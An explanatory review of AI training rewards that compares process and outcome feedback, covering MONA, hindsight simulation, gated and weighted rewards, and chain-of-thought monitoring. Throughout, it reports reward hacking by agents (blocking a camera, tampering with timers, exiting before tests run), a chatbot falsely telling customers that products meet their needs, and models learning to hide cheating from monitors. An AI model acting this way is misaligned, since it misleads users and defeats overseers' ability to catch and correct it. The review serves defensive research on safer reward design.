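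The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

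The overseer in that version was unrealistically good, because the researchers had calculated her approval from a perfect solution to the task. When they added errors to her approval in a simpler version of the experiment, the agent was less reliable unless it was also trained to look several steps ahead. Looking further ahead made it more capable, but when it looked too far ahead, it cheated again.

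MONA's lower scores in these experiments are weak evidence of how much performance it would lose elsewhere. Agents given ordinary training earned their extra reward by writing trivial tests, using forbidden information and blocking a camera, none of which the designers wanted. The experiments did not include a good strategy that the overseer could not understand, so they could not measure the loss that concerned Byrnes.

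### Approval must not depend on the result

An overseer might try to improve her forecasts by checking what a step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and using the success of the copy's loan decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality, and the cheating returned. Step labels made from rollouts have the same weakness.

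As one compromise between a pure forecast and a full replay of the consequences, an overseer could consult a prediction market, where traders bet on how well a step will turn out. That might let her approve plans too complicated for her to assess alone. But traders in the loan task might notice the hidden hints and predict a high score without ever mentioning why. She would then approve the cheating without knowing it.

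A large system would probably need a trained model to do much of the approving, and there is little evidence about how well that works. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with two simple models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. These were small pilots, mostly with one run per setting, and the best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original research. Longer training might produce a competent, honest agent or bring the cheating back.

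MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, but argues that myopic training gives it much less opportunity to game its rewards. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early-2025 systems because they thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by other means. They proposed it for systems whose cheating people might not be able to detect.

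### Move 37

In March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won four. Experts at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but after AlphaGo had won, they came to see it as brilliant.

A human overseer rating each of AlphaGo's moves as it was played would probably have given move 37 a low score. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training rewarded it for winning, whether or not anyone understood them. Farquhar and colleagues agree that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. An agent trained on approval learns to do what its overseer expects to work, much as the managers in Prat's model choose what their investor expects of an able person.

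AlphaGo's move 37 shows that rewarding only approved steps can penalise an excellent choice, but not how often this happens. People remember the move partly because AlphaGo went on to win. Go also suits outcome rewards unusually well, because winning is exactly what the designers wanted. In most other tasks, a surprising plan that earns a high reward could be a discovery, or it could be a way to get the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

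The right policy therefore depends on how common discoveries and cheats are and how much is at stake. Suppose a discovery does 1 unit of good and a cheat does 4 units of harm. If the overseer can't tell them apart, rewarding surprising plans that score well is worthwhile only if more than 80% of them are discoveries. In Go, all such plans are discoveries, so an overseer who insisted on understanding every move would only hold the program back. For an agent running a company's finances, the share could be much lower, and we can't estimate it from move 37.

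An overseer can approve a plan she didn't think of herself, as long as she can see why it would work once the agent proposes it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. It could do better by choosing the best step each time, including steps the expert would not have chosen. But the agent can't learn a plan that looks bad to the overseer at every stage until it succeeds.

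### When the overseer approves a false answer

The overseer's forecast would have been too pessimistic about Move 37, but a forecast can also be too optimistic, especially if the agent's own words influence it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. People usually rate an answer before they know its consequences, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

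In the main setting, a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products. The chatbot can see all the specifications, but the customer has to ask about them. The true value of the advice is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement. If the product does meet it, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if she paid $1,000 when an $800 television would have met her requirement, the value is 0.8.

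Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger language model played the customer and decided what to buy. It gave feedback for one chatbot straight after the conversation, but for another it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the 8K resolution the customer required. They call this hindsight simulation. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, because the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulated facts about the product.

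When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, its ratings rose while the true value of its advice fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, which none of the televisions had. This chatbot told her that two of them had it, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested two such chatbots on 200 people, each randomly assigned to one chatbot. Participants needed a product that met a particular requirement, and they talked to the chatbot before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

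| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, but people who used the one trained on immediate feedback did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, and nobody risked their own money, but the differences are large.

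Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues are solving a different problem. MONA was never meant to prevent flattering or false answers, which are cheats that take one step. They argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it would be safer to keep feedback based on forecasts and find other ways to catch such answers. As evidence, they cite the loan experiment, where basing approval on outcomes brought back the cheating.

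The two results are compatible because they involved different kinds of outcome. In the shop, the outcome showed whether the product met the customer's requirement, which luck didn't affect and the chatbot couldn't change. In the loan task, the outcome was a score that the agent could raise by using information it was supposed to ignore. A rule of thumb from Uesato and colleagues fits both cases. They suggest outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise.

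Overseers in the shop might not have needed to see the outcome. If they had the specifications, they could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before the customer bought anything. The experiment with 200 people compared only immediate feedback and feedback given after simulated outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a better-informed overseer who couldn't see outcomes would have done just as well.

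## How can an AI reward combine a process verdict with the outcome?

The most promising approach is to use the process verdict to rule out illegitimate conduct and then reward results. Adding a process score to an outcome score works less well. A system can learn to earn the process score without succeeding, and a sound but unusual plan may score lower than a conventional plan or a cheat, however developers weight the two scores. In experiments on maths and programming, researchers got better results by giving process rewards only after success, or by using process scores only to select training examples. All these methods depend on a judge who can tell an unfamiliar plan from an illegitimate one. If the judge reads the system's private reasoning, they may also teach the system to hide its intentions.

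### Three plans and a weighted sum

The simplest combined reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w × process score + (1 − w) × outcome

The process score runs from 0 to 1, the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and w is the weight on the process score.

Suppose an agent has to make a slow program run faster, and succeeds if a timer shows the program has met a target. The agent could use a standard technique that the judge knows and likes, reorganise the program in a sound way that the judge has rarely seen, or tamper with the timer. The table shows the average reward for each plan at three weights.

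| Plan | Process score | Chance of success | Reward if w = 0.1 | Reward if w = 0.3 | Reward if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unconventional | 0.2 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Cheat | 0 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Training pushes the agent towards whichever plan earns the most reward on average. The unconventional plan earns more than the conventional one only if the weight w is below 0.27, and more than cheating only if w is above 0.43, so there is no w at which it earns the most. The agent will learn to cheat if w is below 0.31 and to use the conventional plan if w is above 0.31.

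A suitable weight w would exist if the judge scored the unconventional plan above 0.33, or if the plan succeeded more than 86% of the time. But the range of suitable weights would be narrow (0.27 to 0.33 for a process score of 0.4), and developers would rarely know the other numbers well enough to find it.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares process weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in a weighted-sum reward for a small language model that solves maths problems. In the example above, the two larger weights would select the conventional plan and the smallest would select the cheat.

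### Ruling out cheats, then paying for results

Another rule treats the process verdict as a gate:

reward = outcome if the process passes, and 0 if it does not

If the gate requires a process score of at least 0.5, only the conventional plan passes. If it requires 0.1, the unconventional plan passes too and earns 0.80 on average, compared with 0.50 for the conventional plan and 0 for the cheat. So the gate should check only whether a plan is legitimate, not how good it looks, and the plan's quality should be judged by its results.

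This doesn't help if the judge can't tell the unconventional plan from the cheat. If the judge passes both equally often, the cheat always earns more because it succeeds more often. The developers could make the gate strict enough to stop the agent cheating, but the agent would then choose the conventional plan.

The judge doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly bars the unconventional plan 20% of the time, that plan's average reward is still 0.64, and cheating has a lower average reward as long as the judge misses fewer than about two-thirds of cheats. This assumes that the judge errs at random. In practice, a judge may miss one kind of cheat every time, and the agent may learn to use it.

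A reward of zero also gives the agent no reason to prefer an honest failure to a failed attempt at cheating. Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds only 5% of the time. A cheat that works 95% of the time and gets past the judge 10% of the time earns 0.095 on average, nearly twice as much as honest work. Penalising detected cheats fixes this, and in this example any penalty above 0.05 would be enough. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that graders penalise models that try to exploit their test environments, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

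A large penalty would bring back the bias towards conventional plans, because the judge sometimes applies it to honest plans. If the judge penalizes the unconventional plan 20% of the time, a penalty above 0.7 makes the conventional plan the better choice.

### Paying for good reasoning only after success

The best-tested gate works in the opposite direction, by making the process reward depend on success. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used such a rule, which they originally called Posterior-GRPO, to train language models to write programs. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a common training method in which a model produces several answers to the same problem and becomes more likely to give answers like those that score above the group's average. Leaving aside a separate reward for using the right format, the rule is:

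reward = outcome + (outcome × process score)

The outcome is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A second model gives the reasoning that came before the program a process score between 0 and 1, which counts only if the program passes. When all the programs in a group pass, an outcome reward alone would be the same for each, but the process score still gives the model being trained something to learn from.

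A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4% on a set of programming benchmarks before this training, 54.9% after training on outcomes alone, and 58.5% after training with the combined reward. In a test, the scoring model picked the better of two pieces of reasoning only 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even a scoring model this inaccurate can apparently help if it only ranks work that has already succeeded.

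Fan and colleagues also tried adding the process score to the reward whether or not the program worked. Within 50 training steps the process score was close to its maximum, but the programs had stopped improving. Multiplying the process score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict rule.

In maths, the combined reward raised the average score over three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. More than half of that gain came from a competition with only 30 problems, where the model solved ten instead of eight, so the maths result is weaker evidence than the programming results.

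Under this rule, the unconventional plan in the example would still earn less than the conventional one, averaging 0.96 against 1.00, while the cheat would average 0.95. No weight on the process score would put the unconventional plan first, because it beats the conventional plan only with a weight below 0.88 and the cheat only with a weight above 0.94. The rule stops an agent from collecting process rewards for work that fails, but an agent that cheats successfully still gets the outcome reward. The rule therefore suits tasks where the tests are hard to cheat.

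Even a small process reward can help in such tasks. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the process weight in a reward that also depended on whether the final answer was right. Without a process reward, reinforcement learning made the model worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. A process weight of 0.2 reversed this decline.

*ConsensusBench* (2026) describes combining process and outcome rewards through a weighted sum, a rule that gives priority to the outcome, or a curriculum that changes the balance during training. The curriculum begins with process rewards alone and doesn't require a final answer at first. The process score is the share of a set of "consensus nodes" that a solution reaches, so a correct solution that takes a different route could score poorly.

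### Using the process verdict to choose examples

Developers can also leave the process score out of the reward and use it only to decide which attempts the model learns from. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a filter that keeps attempts where the process score and the outcome agree.

One aim of combining a process verdict with the outcome is to stop models learning from answers they got right by luck. In one example, a model had to find the smallest number of weighings that would identify a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It gave the right answer, two, but its first step was to weigh the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which would not balance even if all four were genuine.

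The filter works in four steps:

1. The model makes more attempts at each problem than the training will use.
2. A checker confirms the final answers, and a second model scores every step of the reasoning. Each attempt's process score is the average over its steps, with a penalty for attempts that have only one step or too many.
3. The filter divides the attempts into right and wrong answers and decides how many of each to keep, as close to equal numbers as possible.
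4. It keeps the right answers with the highest process scores. One version picks the wrong answers at random, and another keeps those with the lowest process scores.

Ordinary outcome rewards then train the model on whatever is left. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Outcome reward only | Process score added to reward | Filter ranks right answers only | Filter ranks right and wrong answers |
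|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the process score to the reward did worse than using outcome rewards alone in all three models. The models learned to write long, repetitive solutions because the extra steps raised the average score. On LLaMA, the version of the filter that also ranked wrong answers did slightly worse than outcome rewards alone, although Ye and colleagues describe the filter's gains as consistent.

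The filter is also fairly crude. Before training, an AI judge found flawed reasoning in 26% of one model's right answers. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest process scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, but discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of the answers the filter kept still had flawed reasoning, and the judge found no flaw in roughly two-thirds of the discarded answers. After training, 6% of right answers had flawed reasoning with the filter, compared with 8% without it.

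Ye and colleagues warn that if the scoring model is biased towards certain patterns of reasoning, the filter may discard valid solutions that use other patterns. For example, suppose the agent tries each of the three plans 100 times and the filter keeps half of the 300 attempts. There are 225 successes and 75 failures, so the filter keeps all the failures and the 75 successes with the highest process scores, of which 50 are conventional and 25 unconventional. The only cheats it keeps are failures, so training discourages cheating.

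Suppose the agent has stopped cheating and tries each of the other two plans 100 times. The conventional plan succeeds 50 times and the unconventional plan 80 times. The filter keeps all 50 conventional successes and discards all 80 unconventional ones, but it keeps some of the unconventional failures, so training steers the agent away from the plan that works best.

### Scoring a step by the progress it makes

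The unconventional plan does badly under these rules because the judge underrates it. Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, avoid asking whether a step looks right and instead score how much it helps:

process reward for a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

A separate model, called the prover, supplies the two chances. Its success must depend on the step, because a prover that could solve the problem from any starting point would give a useful step and a useless one the same score.

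If reorganising the program raises the prover's chance of meeting the speed target from 50% to 80%, the agent earns 0.30 for that step, even if the step looks odd. Restating the task correctly earns nothing, because it leaves that chance unchanged. Setlur and colleagues used a model trained to predict progress to guide a search for solutions. Accuracy was more than 8% higher than with a model that predicted only the outcome, and the search used computing power 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently.

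But a step can make a good measured result more likely without achieving what the designers want. Tampering with the timer, for example, earns 0.45 if it raises the chance of meeting the target from 50% to 95%. In the MONA experiments, cheating returned when approval depended on what a step led to, and a progress score has the same weakness. A progress score could replace a judge's opinion of how promising a plan is, but developers would still need a gate to rule out cheats.

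### When the system learns to please the judge

The failed attempts to add process scores to the reward match DeepSeek's experience training a reasoning model, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company tried process reward models and dropped them for three reasons. First, a single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned judge leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still thought such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, where the system being judged isn't learning from the scores.

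Later in 2025, DeepSeek did reward a model based on judgments of its reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a model that writes mathematical proofs. A correct final answer does not make a proof valid, and many problems have no numerical answer to check, so a verifier reads the complete proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Another model checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The proof writer also assesses its own proof and earns part of its reward for doing so accurately. As the writer improves, DeepSeek uses more computing power to label proofs that are hard to judge, then retrains the verifier on them. The model reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

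This approach addresses each of the earlier objections. The verifier judges whole proofs, so nobody has to define a step. Other models check its criticisms, and it keeps training alongside the model that writes the proofs. But proofs suit this approach unusually well, because their correctness depends only on what is written. A business plan can be well argued and still fail, so a judge of business plans needs outcomes to learn whether its standards are good.

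Having another judge assess the finished work can help detect a system that has only learned to score well with its training judge. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write web pages, combines overall rewards with penalties for individual lines of code. Its training rewards use scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 judges the final results. A further comparison uses a model that is shown only the request and the finished pages, not the code or any reward score. Using a separate judge is a useful precaution, but the two Claude models come from the same company and may miss some of the same flaws.

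### Rewarding visible reasoning can teach concealment

Many language models work through a problem in writing before answering. This chain of thought can reveal that a model intends to cheat. If a judge lowers the reward whenever it finds such an intention, the model can learn to cheat less or to stop writing the intention down.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested such a reward in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. They used a weaker model as a monitor, and it caught far more cheating when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers added the chain-of-thought monitor's verdict to the reward, a small amount of training reduced cheating. After too much training,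 the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its chain of thought, so the monitor could no longer catch it.

Fan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both score written reasoning, but neither study tested whether this encourages concealment. Reasoning with fewer errors isn't necessarily more candid. Filtering also teaches a model to conceal cheating if the filter discards cheats the model admits to and keeps those it doesn't mention.

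OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out initial guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that automated graders be unable to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This recommendation describes good practice and is not evidence that OpenAI has always followed it.

OpenAI had already broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of training runs in which graders could read the chain of thought. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake with three models, in 8% of training episodes.

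OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards, and the models scored about the same as before on a test of how well a monitor could read them. Redwood Research thought these results removed about 80% of the concern about the mistake, but pointed out that a small effect could have escaped notice. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without much change in its average reward or its test score. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed such worrying statements at around 3%.

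Hiding a model's chain of thought from the grader may not be enough to keep it candid. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits. The evidence on reinforcement learning in general has become less reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that it can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although the study's measures were imperfect and indirect. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*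 (2026), the company now checks during training, as well as before release, how easy its models are to monitor.

A process judge should therefore read the agent's actions and the plan it submits for judgement, but not its chain of thought. A separate monitor can read the chain of thought and alert people to problems, as long as its findings don't affect the reward.

### A staged reward

These pieces combine into an AI version of staged unblinding. In the speed example, the agent first submits its plan and its changes to the program. A judge who can't see the timer or the chain of thought records whether the plan is legitimate, how good it looks and how likely it is to succeed. The training system stores this locked verdict where the agent can't alter it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend similar protection for transcripts of agents' actions, such as storage where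 nobody can edit a record once it is written.

The system then reveals the outcome, which it should measure with a timer that the agent can't reach, and a fixed rule computes the reward. One possible rule is:

reward = outcome × (1 + 0.2 × process score) if the plan is legitimate, and −0.3 if it is not

If the judge makes no mistakes about legitimacy, the unconventional plan receives an average reward of 0.83, the conventional one 0.60 and the cheat −0.30. If the judge wrongly bars the unconventional plan 20% of the time, that plan's average falls to 0.61, barely above the conventional plan's. It would therefore be worth measuring, before training begins, how often the judge wrongly bars unfamiliar plans.

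The outcome can't make an illegitimate plan legitimate under this rule. But people could inspect the work when the result is surprisingly good, since a program that suddenly appears to run 100 times faster may have a broken timer. As with a registered report, the developers should decide beforehand what would trigger an inspection and what the inspection could change.

Finally, the developers pool the outcomes of many plans and use them to correct the judge's forecasts. If the judge gives reorganised programs a 20% chance of meeting the target and 80% of them do, it needs to raise its forecasts for such programs. But pooled outcomes can't correct its judgments of legitimacy. The cheat has the best record of the three plans, so a judge trained to approve whatever succeeds would learn to approve cheating. To test the gate, developers would need people to inspect a random sample of the plans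 it passed and barred. They could also submit known cheats and count how many it passes. They should remove any cheats they find before using the outcomes to correct the forecasts.

Researchers have tested parts of this design, but no published experiment seems to have tested all of it together:

| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The judge scores a step before seeing its result | Tested in the three MONA environments, mostly with an unrealistically good judge or a simple task |
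| The system stores the verdict before the reveal | Standard in forensic unmasking, but a proposal for AI rewards |
| The process reward depends on success | Tested by Fan and colleagues on models of up to 7 billion parameters |
| A gate rules out illegitimate plans, and outcomes decide the rest | A proposal, supported here only by worked examples |
| Pooled outcomes correct the judge's forecasts | A proposal, although DeepSeek has retrained a judge of proofs as the system it judges improved |

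A direct test could use a programming task with a known cheat and a sound solution that the judge has never seen. Researchers would train some agents on outcomes alone, others on a weighted sum and others on the staged reward, then count how often each agent cheated and how often it found the unfamiliar solution. They would need to report both counts, because an agent that used only the standard technique would never cheat but would also never find the unfamiliar solution.
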